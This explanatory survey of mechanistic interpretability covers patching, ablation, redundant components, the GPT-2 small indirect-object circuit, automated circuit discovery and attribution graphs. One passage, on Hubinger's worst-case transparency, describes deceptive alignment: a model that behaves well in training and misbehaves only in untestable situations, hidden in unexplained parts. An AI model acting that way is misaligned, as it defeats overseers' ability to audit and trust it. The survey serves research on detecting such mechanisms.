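# The scope of interpretability analysis, from single circuits to whole models and groups of models

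## What an interpretability analysis takes as its unit

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers choose the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term mechanistic interpretability for work that examines a network's internals and backs its causal claims with interventions.

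The unit of analysis is whatever an explanation or audit is about. It can be one neuron, a group of connected parts, a whole network, or several networks that exchange messages. A poor choice of unit can hide a cause completely.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A neuron is a single number in one of these vectors, usually inside an MLP.

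Each module adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after layer k is

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ),

where h′ₖ is the stream once the attention module of that layer has added its part. The final state is therefore the original token vectors plus everything that every module added on the way, and the network converts it into a probability for each possible next token. Because the contributions add up, an analyst can remove or change one of them and let the rest of the computation run on. Any part that allows this, such as a head or a neuron, is a component. Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations, the values that components take while the network runs, differ with every input.

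A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the activations represent, often as a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They need to test this claim, mainly by measuring faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full model does.

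In ablation, the analyst removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and observes what changes. In patching, the analyst replaces an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component handles information about the landmark. Zeroing the same component would disrupt everything it contributes, including any role it has in English grammar.

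A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but does not show whether the network uses it. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of features, few of them active at a time, whose weighted sum approximates an activation. Researchers usually obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns each activation vector into a list of feature strengths and then rebuilds the vector from that list. The list is usually much longer than the vector, but nearly all its entries are zero.

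### Candidate units and their costs

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, surveyed the units that causal studies of networks have used. They call them mediators, because each stands between the input and the output, and the usual measure of a mediator z is its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is some measure of the output on input x, such as the probability of the right answer. The analyst measures m with z at its natural value z₁, measures it again with z forced to another value z₂, and takes the difference. The formula works for a unit of any size. Their comparison of the candidates is roughly as follows.

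| Unit | Number of candidates | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Few | Even slow methods can cover every one | Carries many features at once, so its role stays opaque |
| Attention head | Far fewer than neurons | Easy to list; combines information from several tokens | Usually has several roles; other heads may compensate for its loss |
| Single neuron | Many, but finite | Fine-grained and easy to list | Often responds to unrelated things |
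| Set of neurons | 2ⁿ for n neurons | Can capture joint effects | Too many sets to test; may still mix several concepts |
| Direction or subspace | Infinite | Can match a readable concept more closely | The search usually requires extra trained parameters |
| Non-linear structure | Infinite | Fits cases such as the circular layout of weekdays | Few studies have looked for it systematically |

One neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so any single label for it would be wrong most of the time. This problem has shaped much of the field and led researchers to study directions in activation space instead. The drawback is that nobody can list every direction, whereas an analyst can test every neuron in turn, with the work growing in proportion to the number of neurons.

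Some behaviour cannot be explained by studying one small unit. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flock of birds, where a rule such as steering towards the average heading of one's neighbours never shows up in the study of a lone bird. The paper also separates three levels of claim about grammar in a language model: that it completes sentences grammatically, that it first locates the subject and then matches the verb to it, and that a given set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular. Evidence for the claim about neurons does not automatically support the other two.

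### Scope over parts, inputs and models

The scope of an interpretability analysis depends on how many components, prompts and models it covers, and these three can vary independently. A study can trace every layer on a single sentence, or follow a single attention head through an entire corpus.

The range of inputs an analysis covers is the easiest part of its scope to overstate. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. Even within those prompts, patching finds only what differs between the two runs. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out components that deal with the person. It misses components that make the answer a country, since the answer to both prompts is a country. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers derive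 from a whole dataset of queries, from circuits for one query. The two kinds of circuit can look alike yet support very different claims.

Researchers often assume that features and circuits recur across networks, and He et al. list this among the founding assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. The assumption may fail even between successive versions of one system. If a developer keeps training a model after release, an earlier analysis describes a version that is no longer in use.

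The word "local" is used for both of the first two dimensions, inputs and parts. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it for methods that apply to single predictions. Mueller and colleagues describe current causal work as "highly localized" because it points to particular regions of the network. From here on, "local" refers only to inputs. A local explanation holds for one input or a small set of inputs, however many components it mentions, and a global explanation holds for every input in a stated domain. An analysis of only some components is called partial.

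### A network with two identical signals

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two components, A and B, that each copy x. Its output is the larger of the two, y = max(A, B). When x is 5, both components equal 5, and so does y. Setting either component to zero leaves y at 5, but setting both to zero reduces y to 0.

An analyst who removes components one at a time, and lists those whose removal changes the output, ends up with an empty list even though A and B carry the entire signal. The experiments contained no error and covered every component, and repeating them on every positive input would give the same result. They miss A and B because they take a single component as the unit of analysis. Removing A and B together has a measured effect of 5, which is the whole output.

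Injecting a value instead of removing one helps here. If the input is 0, so that everything in the network is zero, setting either A or B alone to 5 raises y to 5. If the maximum is replaced with a minimum, y = min(A, B), removing either component destroys the output, and injecting either one alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda work through both patterns as OR and AND gates, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends using both kinds of intervention for this reason. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that patching identifies a sufficient way to control the behaviour, which need not be necessary or the only one. Component A in the original network is an example, because B alone can also produce the output.

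Testing sets of components would detect the pair, but it could require too many tests. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the redundancy may involve more than three components. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as a compromise.

It is less clear how often real networks look like this. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical treatment, describes redundant causes as ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller also considers redundancy common, but noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown the strict case in a large language model, where several simultaneous causes each have no visible effect on their own. Usually the contributions add up, and each component has a measurable effect. Researchers had already documented a related pattern, in which a backup component takes over only after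 the main one fails. The takeover tends to be incomplete. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original component's measured effect was smaller but still detectable.

Later work narrows the gap a little. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections behind one sentence-completion task into logical gates and finds OR gates among them, typically between functions in nearby layers. But an OR gate can also represent a backup component, so this finding doesn't settle Mueller's question.

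Even when contributions are additive, an analyst can miss the effect of removing one, depending on what they measure. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a model in which several carriers push a score towards a decision threshold. Patching in one carrier can be enough to flip the decision. Ablating one lowers the score, but if the remaining carriers still keep it above the threshold, the decision does not change, and an analyst who records only decisions sees no effect.

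The choice of endpoint can hide causes in another way. In Pythia 70M, a small open language model, earlier researchers had found a feature that promotes the next item in a list, but they found no features feeding into it. Their method kept only components that affected the final prediction. Mueller reran the analysis to explain that feature's activation instead, and found a chain that began with features for particular numbers in the lowest layer, followed by features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

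### Showing that a mechanism exists, and showing that none does

The claim that a network contains a mechanism for some behaviour means that some set of components C produces the behaviour on some input x, so one good example proves it. The claim that the network contains no such mechanism means that no set C produces the behaviour on any input x in the domain. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and it may involve an overlooked pair of components or an untried prompt. In the toy network, it is true that no component matters on its own but false that nothing in the network carries the signal, and removing components one at a time cannot distinguish these two claims.

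The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger drew the same distinction for audits. His *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) contrasts best-case transparency, where the analyst picks a piece of the model and explains it, with worst-case transparency, where the analyst asks "does X exist in the model anywhere?" The labels describe coverage, since a best-case analyst can choose the pieces that are easiest to explain. Hubinger thinks safety is mostly a worst-case matter because it requires that no part of the model be dangerous. He worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to get through it. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that testers cannot simulate, so they would have no input that triggers the misbehavior. Explaining most of the pieces would not be enough either, because the deception could be in the unexplained pieces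 or in the interaction of pieces that each look harmless.

Hubinger requires worst-case tools to work only on the models that ordinary training produces, not on every conceivable network. One possible approach is to explain a model piece by piece until nothing is left unexplained, although he expects it to be easier to train models to be transparent.

Barez and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but verifying its absence takes internal analysis. They also name incompleteness as a main weakness of internal analysis. Authors often obscure the tension between these two points by leaving their assumptions unstated. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in the field, lists "circuit completeness" for patching (the chosen components account for all causal pathways) and "feature completeness" for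 sparse autoencoders (the dictionary captures every feature that matters causally). Both are claims about absence. An author who presents a circuit as the whole mechanism is asserting that no other pathway exists, usually with evidence only for the pathways in the circuit.

Kästner and Crook, two philosophers of science, argue that safety requires knowledge of how a system works as a whole. People who deploy a system in a high-stakes setting must anticipate how it will handle untried inputs, and there are too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Methods that explain one decision at a time show which parts of the input mattered in that case, but even many such explanations do not explain the whole system. They argue that researchers must therefore uncover its functional organisation, meaning which components matter and how they work together. Their example is CLIP, an image model that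 mistook an apple for a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it, an error that ordinary testing had not predicted. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and similar errors easy to predict.

The argument rests on assumptions about scope, most of which appear in the replies to critics. Critics object that a model with 175 billion parameters is hopelessly complex, and the reply is that patterns recur within a network and that fairly abstract descriptions will often do. Critics also object to the cost, and the reply is that insights should transfer from one model to similar ones. Each of these assumptions may hold for common behaviour and still fail for the rare mechanism that concerns Hubinger, since an abstract description leaves some things out. The evidence is also narrower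 than the conclusion. The CLIP error required knowledge of certain neurons, and the main success story, a curve-detecting circuit of some 50,000 parameters, lies in the first five layers of an image classifier. That circuit is strong evidence that people can understand one mechanism in detail, but it leaves open whether they can understand a whole network that way.

### Learned parts, in the system and in the toolkit

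A learned component is a part produced by training rather than written by a person. The term applies first to the system under study. In a language model, nearly everything of interest is learned. In a program that combines a hand-written search procedure with a trained evaluator, only the evaluator is learned. An analyst can read the search procedure's code but must experiment on the evaluator.

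Some of the analyst's own tools are also trained, including probes, sparse dictionaries and replacement models, which are more readable substitutes for parts of a network that researchers analyse in their place. Mueller and colleagues draw a basic distinction between neurons and heads, which are native to the model, and directions, which generally need extra parameters trained on top of it. That training introduces confounds. For example, a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Barez and colleagues say that many features extracted by sparse autoencoders may have no causal role, and they list the instability of features between training runs as a known failure mode.

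When a tool finds a feature, an analyst can test whether it exists in the original network by intervening on it there. Claims that a feature is absent are harder to test, because the analyst has nothing to intervene on. If a dictionary contains no feature for deception, the model may lack one or the dictionary may have missed it.

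## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how the model continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

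The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random first names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score a network gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object scored higher than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time.

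### Seven classes of heads

A model can do this task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads implement this procedure. The table lists these heads roughly in the order they act. A head "attends to" a token when it takes information from that token's position.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
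|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" with the help of the previous-token heads, which also signals a repeated name |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the subject (S) |
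| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name to the output if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both where the first "John" stood and which name it was. To separate these signals, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with a different name order, different names, or both. The resulting logit difference came close to

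2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok,

where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The circuit unexpectedly includes attention heads, called negative name movers, that make the right answer less likely. "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates that these heads may keep the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

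### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary patching mixes direct and indirect effects, because changing one head also changes every later head that uses its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one head's effect on a chosen receiver, which can be the final output or an input to another head.

1. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and saves all the activations.
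2. The analyst runs the original prompt again with the chosen head set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head held at its original value. The MLPs recompute as usual. The analyst records what would reach the receiver.
3. In a last run on the original prompt, the analyst gives the receiver that recorded value, lets everything after it run normally, and measures the change in logit difference.

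Each measurement averaged more than 200 pairs of prompts. The search began at the output, where only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them raised the logit difference, and two lowered it. The three that raised it gave the indirect object an average of 59 per cent of their attention, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers passed names directly through each head's weights. For these three heads, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

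The next receiver was the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four heads strongly affected these queries, and the team called them S-inhibition heads. Repeating the step on the inputs of those four heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing back from the induction heads led to the previous-token heads. At every stage, a person had to look at attention patterns, guess a function and design a test for it. The team skipped some planned checks on the early heads for lack of time.

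### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F(C) be the average logit difference after ablating every head outside C. Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar of the template. They did not ablate any MLPs. They proposed three criteria for evaluating the circuit.

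- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C, where C∖K means C without K.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C there should be some subset K of the other heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The completeness test reveals a second route that the circuit omits. If a set of components K contains the entire known route, removing K from both the circuit and the full model makes the circuit fail, while the full model still succeeds through the second route.

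The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the behaviour by this measure. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of 0.1. It would be the better explanation on faithfulness alone, and only the completeness test showed that it was missing more than the larger circuit.

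A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The full model evidently has resources that the circuit lacks. The subsets with these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not identify what the circuit was missing. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the logit difference. Theorists have since distinguished several kinds of minimality and studied how hard it is to find minimal circuits.

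### Backup heads and one-at-a-time tests

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started to copy the name in their place. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one began to increase it. The cause is unknown, but the researchers suspect dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

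If heads were judged only by the effect of removing them, the name movers would seem nearly irrelevant, because backup heads compensate for their loss. Path patching found the name movers because it holds the other heads at their original values, which prevents the backups from compensating. The backups do little in the intact model, so the researchers had to remove the heads that each one stands in for before they could show that it mattered. Analysing larger units does not automatically prevent such mistakes, since the misleading 5 per cent drop came from removing the whole class of name movers.

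The MLPs behave similarly. Removing any single MLP after the first does little harm, but removing all of them lowers the average logit difference to −1.1, so "John" gets the higher logit on average.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this problem is general. The measured effect of an ablation combines what the component was doing with how the rest of the network responds, and the amount of self-repair varies between inputs. They compare this to experiments on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. They conclude that an intervention can show that a component is causally relevant without showing its causal role. To show its role, researchers must state what operation the component performs and predict which downstream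 quantities should change and which should not.

By that standard, the evidence for the name movers is good because the copying test checked a specific operation. The evidence for the induction heads is weaker. Earlier work had described such heads as continuing repeated text, but in this circuit they supply a signal about position, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how they do so.

### Automated search and its cost

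Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching part of this work with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are connections from one component to a later one. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. For each edge, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge permanently if

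D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ.

Here G is the full model, H is the current graph, H_new is H without that edge, and τ is a threshold that the user sets. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges because each head has three inputs, and each input can draw on every earlier component. ACDC tests every edge separately. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of edges, and each test also takes longer in the larger model.

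On a task where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC had more difficulty with the IOI circuit, whose manual version contains 1,041 edges. It missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. Results also changed with the choice of metric and corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues add that the manually found circuits they used for comparison may include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

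Attribution patching avoids the separate tests by estimating every effect from gradients. If a component has the value z₁ on the original prompt and z₂ on the altered one, replacing z₁ with z₂ changes the metric m by

Δm ≈ (z₂ − z₁) · ∂m/∂z.

Computing all the terms takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the number of edges. The estimate is poor where m does not change linearly between z₁ and z₂. A refinement called integrated gradients addresses this by combining gradients from several intermediate points. Other researchers have searched for circuits of learned features instead of heads.

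To compare such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They rescale faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the model with everything ablated, so that 1 means the circuit matches the full model. They compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and use the area between the resulting curve and 1 as an error score. The table gives some of the errors on the IOI task (lower is better).

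| Method | Cost | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | Grows with the number of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | A fixed number of passes | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs | The same, repeated for 5 steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over edges | A training run | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory |
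| Random choice of edges | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The approximation loses almost no accuracy on GPT-2 small, and it makes the search feasible in a model with 8 billion parameters. It even beats exact patching on Qwen. The researchers suggest that exact patching did worse there partly because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and partly because scoring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. However, the learned mask considers edges jointly, and it was not the best method overall either.

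Errors rise on harder tasks, and the best method had an error of 0.18 on Llama for a set of difficult school science questions. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method ranks the right edges highest. The best method scored 0.81 on this check, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

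### Is it the only circuit?

The circuit that each of these methods returns depends on how the analyst removes the rest of the model, which is one reason to doubt that it is the only circuit for the task. Mueller and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues (2024), note that the altered prompt largely defines the task, as it did with the Merkel and Biden prompts. On GPT-2 small, circuits found by attribution patching had an error of 0.03 when the search used activations from altered prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. Part of this difference arises because the evaluation also used altered prompts.

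More fundamentally, the tests may never be able to single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They found 85 different circuits within it that each did this perfectly.

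They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tried two ways of building XOR from simpler logic gates. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches between algorithm variables and neurons, so even a perfect match did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

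That network is tiny, and its circuits may differ from those of a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Its method learns which edges to keep, sets the others to zero, and rewards subgraphs that perform the task with few edges. After finding one subgraph, the method searches again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

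Two of the resulting subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges in the pair. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46. Over 20 searches, the subgraphs averaged 929 edges and had 11 in common. Pairs of subgraphs for other standard tasks overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

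Existing methods showed similar instability. Repeated runs of ACDC at a fixed threshold gave different circuits when only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer changed, even though that order doesn't affect the model's computation. The circuits averaged 353 edges and shared 174 when the replacement values came from altered prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and shared 302.

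The results are strong evidence against treating the subgraph found by one search as the only mechanism. The paper's claim that GPT-2 small normally runs many separate IOI circuits side by side is less certain. Removing the first subgraph cut accuracy to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give, even though almost all of the second subgraph remained. If the second subgraph worked independently in the intact model, the model should still have been able to do the task, unless that subgraph depends heavily on the 96 shared edges.

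The 11 edges common to all 20 subgraphs also look like a core, since they reach over 90 per cent accuracy on their own. Just three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, reach 86.7 per cent. Oddly, Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover. A possible explanation is that setting its other inputs to zero makes it attend evenly to every token. It would then suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. The chain would therefore solve the task in a way that the intact model may never use.

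Chen and colleagues deny that the chain is essential. Searches that excluded all three edges failed on the full task, averaging 52.3 per cent, but succeeded when the researchers separated prompts that name the indirect object first from prompts that name it second. This success supports their claim less than it seems to, because within each group the right answer is always in the same position in the list of names, so a subgraph could succeed by copying the first or second name without detecting the repetition.

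Stricter tests also rule out more alternative circuits. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the circuits only had to get the names right, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The paper's theorem gives a reason for this. Suppose the full model's top token has a logit at least γ higher than any other token's, and a circuit changes each logit by at most δ. The gap is then still at least γ − 2δ, so any circuit with δ < γ/2 gives the same answers. The theorem assumes that there are two dissimilar sets of edges with nearly equal effects. The paper argues that there should be, because the number of possible sets grows so quickly with model size.

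### Prediction and control without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers could accept any explanation that supports prediction or control, even if it isn't unique. Two different circuits could then both be acceptable. This standard works well for some purposes. For example, removing the first subgraph in the Rome experiment disabled the task, which is useful to know whether or not that subgraph is the only explanation. The standard works less well for someone who wants assurance that a model has lost an ability, because that person needs to know every way the model can perform the task.

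Hu and colleagues propose a different solution in their principles for inferring mechanisms. They recommend that researchers check how far a result depends on the measurement, treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and separate information that the network uses from information that is merely present. After establishing the components' roles and how they depend on each other, researchers should look for what stays constant across conditions. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. On this view, "GPT-2 small drops the repeated name" may be a safer claim than "these 26 heads identify the indirect object". However, the algorithm may not be unique either, as the XOR network showed.

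Wang and colleagues tested their account by using it to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating the indirect object should cause more errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the drink. The model then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account does not explain.

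The circuit therefore explains attention heads in one model on one family of prompts. It takes the MLPs as given and does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. It also does not explain the model's ordinary failures, which are more common under stricter scoring than the 0.7 per cent suggests. Mueller and colleagues measured 92 per cent accuracy on their version of the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent.

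On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backups also help predict the next token, while the negative name movers still work against the correct prediction. A label such as "name mover" therefore describes what a head does on IOI prompts and may not describe its general function. A preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, also found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them attended to neither name.

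## Attribution graphs for single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The work on indirect objects explains attention heads and takes the MLPs as given. Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 instead use a method that breaks the MLPs into millions of learned features and takes the attention patterns as given. The method also covers a single prompt at a time rather than a family of prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each one contributed to later features and to the next token.

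### Replacing the MLPs with learned features

A sparse autoencoder finds features in an activation at one point in the network, but it doesn't show how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation, using a sparse dictionary of features to predict the MLP's output from its input. An analyst can then trace the effect of one feature on another through the transcoder instead of the MLP's neurons.

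Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k and yₖ is the output of the MLP there, the feature activations aₖ and the predicted output ŷₖ are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁→ₖ a₁ + D₂→ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖ→ₖ aₖ.

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the encoder matrices E and decoder matrices D to minimise the squared error ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖², summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features.

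Graphs are shorter when transcoder features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer.

The researchers trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest Haiku dictionary had about 235 features active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 88 features and 11.5 per cent for the research model.

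The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which removed the easiest ones. The 50 per cent figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose dictionary reconstructs the MLPs less accurately.

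### Building a graph for one prompt

The substitute gives a different answer from the original model half the time, which makes it unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. Their procedure starts from a trained transcoder and has six steps.

1. The analyst runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide. The substitute uses these recorded values as constants.
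2. The analyst adds an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's real output. If the MLP wrote 5 in some direction and the transcoder predicted 4, the error node supplies the missing 1.
3. The analyst computes an edge from each active feature s to each later feature t. Its weight is a_s × w(s→t), where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from the decoder of s to the encoder of t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Everything between features is now linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.
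4. The analyst prunes the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.
5. The analyst groups features that play similar roles into "supernodes" and labels them.
6. The analyst changes the activations of a group in the original model and checks whether the effects match the graph.

Pruning requires a measure of indirect influence. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute edge weights, scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so the matrix

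B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

The researchers grouped features by hand because no automatic clustering method produced all the groups they needed. In one example, the research model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this task.

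Error nodes make the repaired substitute's output identical to Haiku's however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. The graph describes the substitute, and only the interventions in the last step test whether it also describes Haiku.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues begin with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might identify the state first, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

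In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the logit of "Austin", directly and by activating a "say Austin" group. The Dallas features also have direct edges to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

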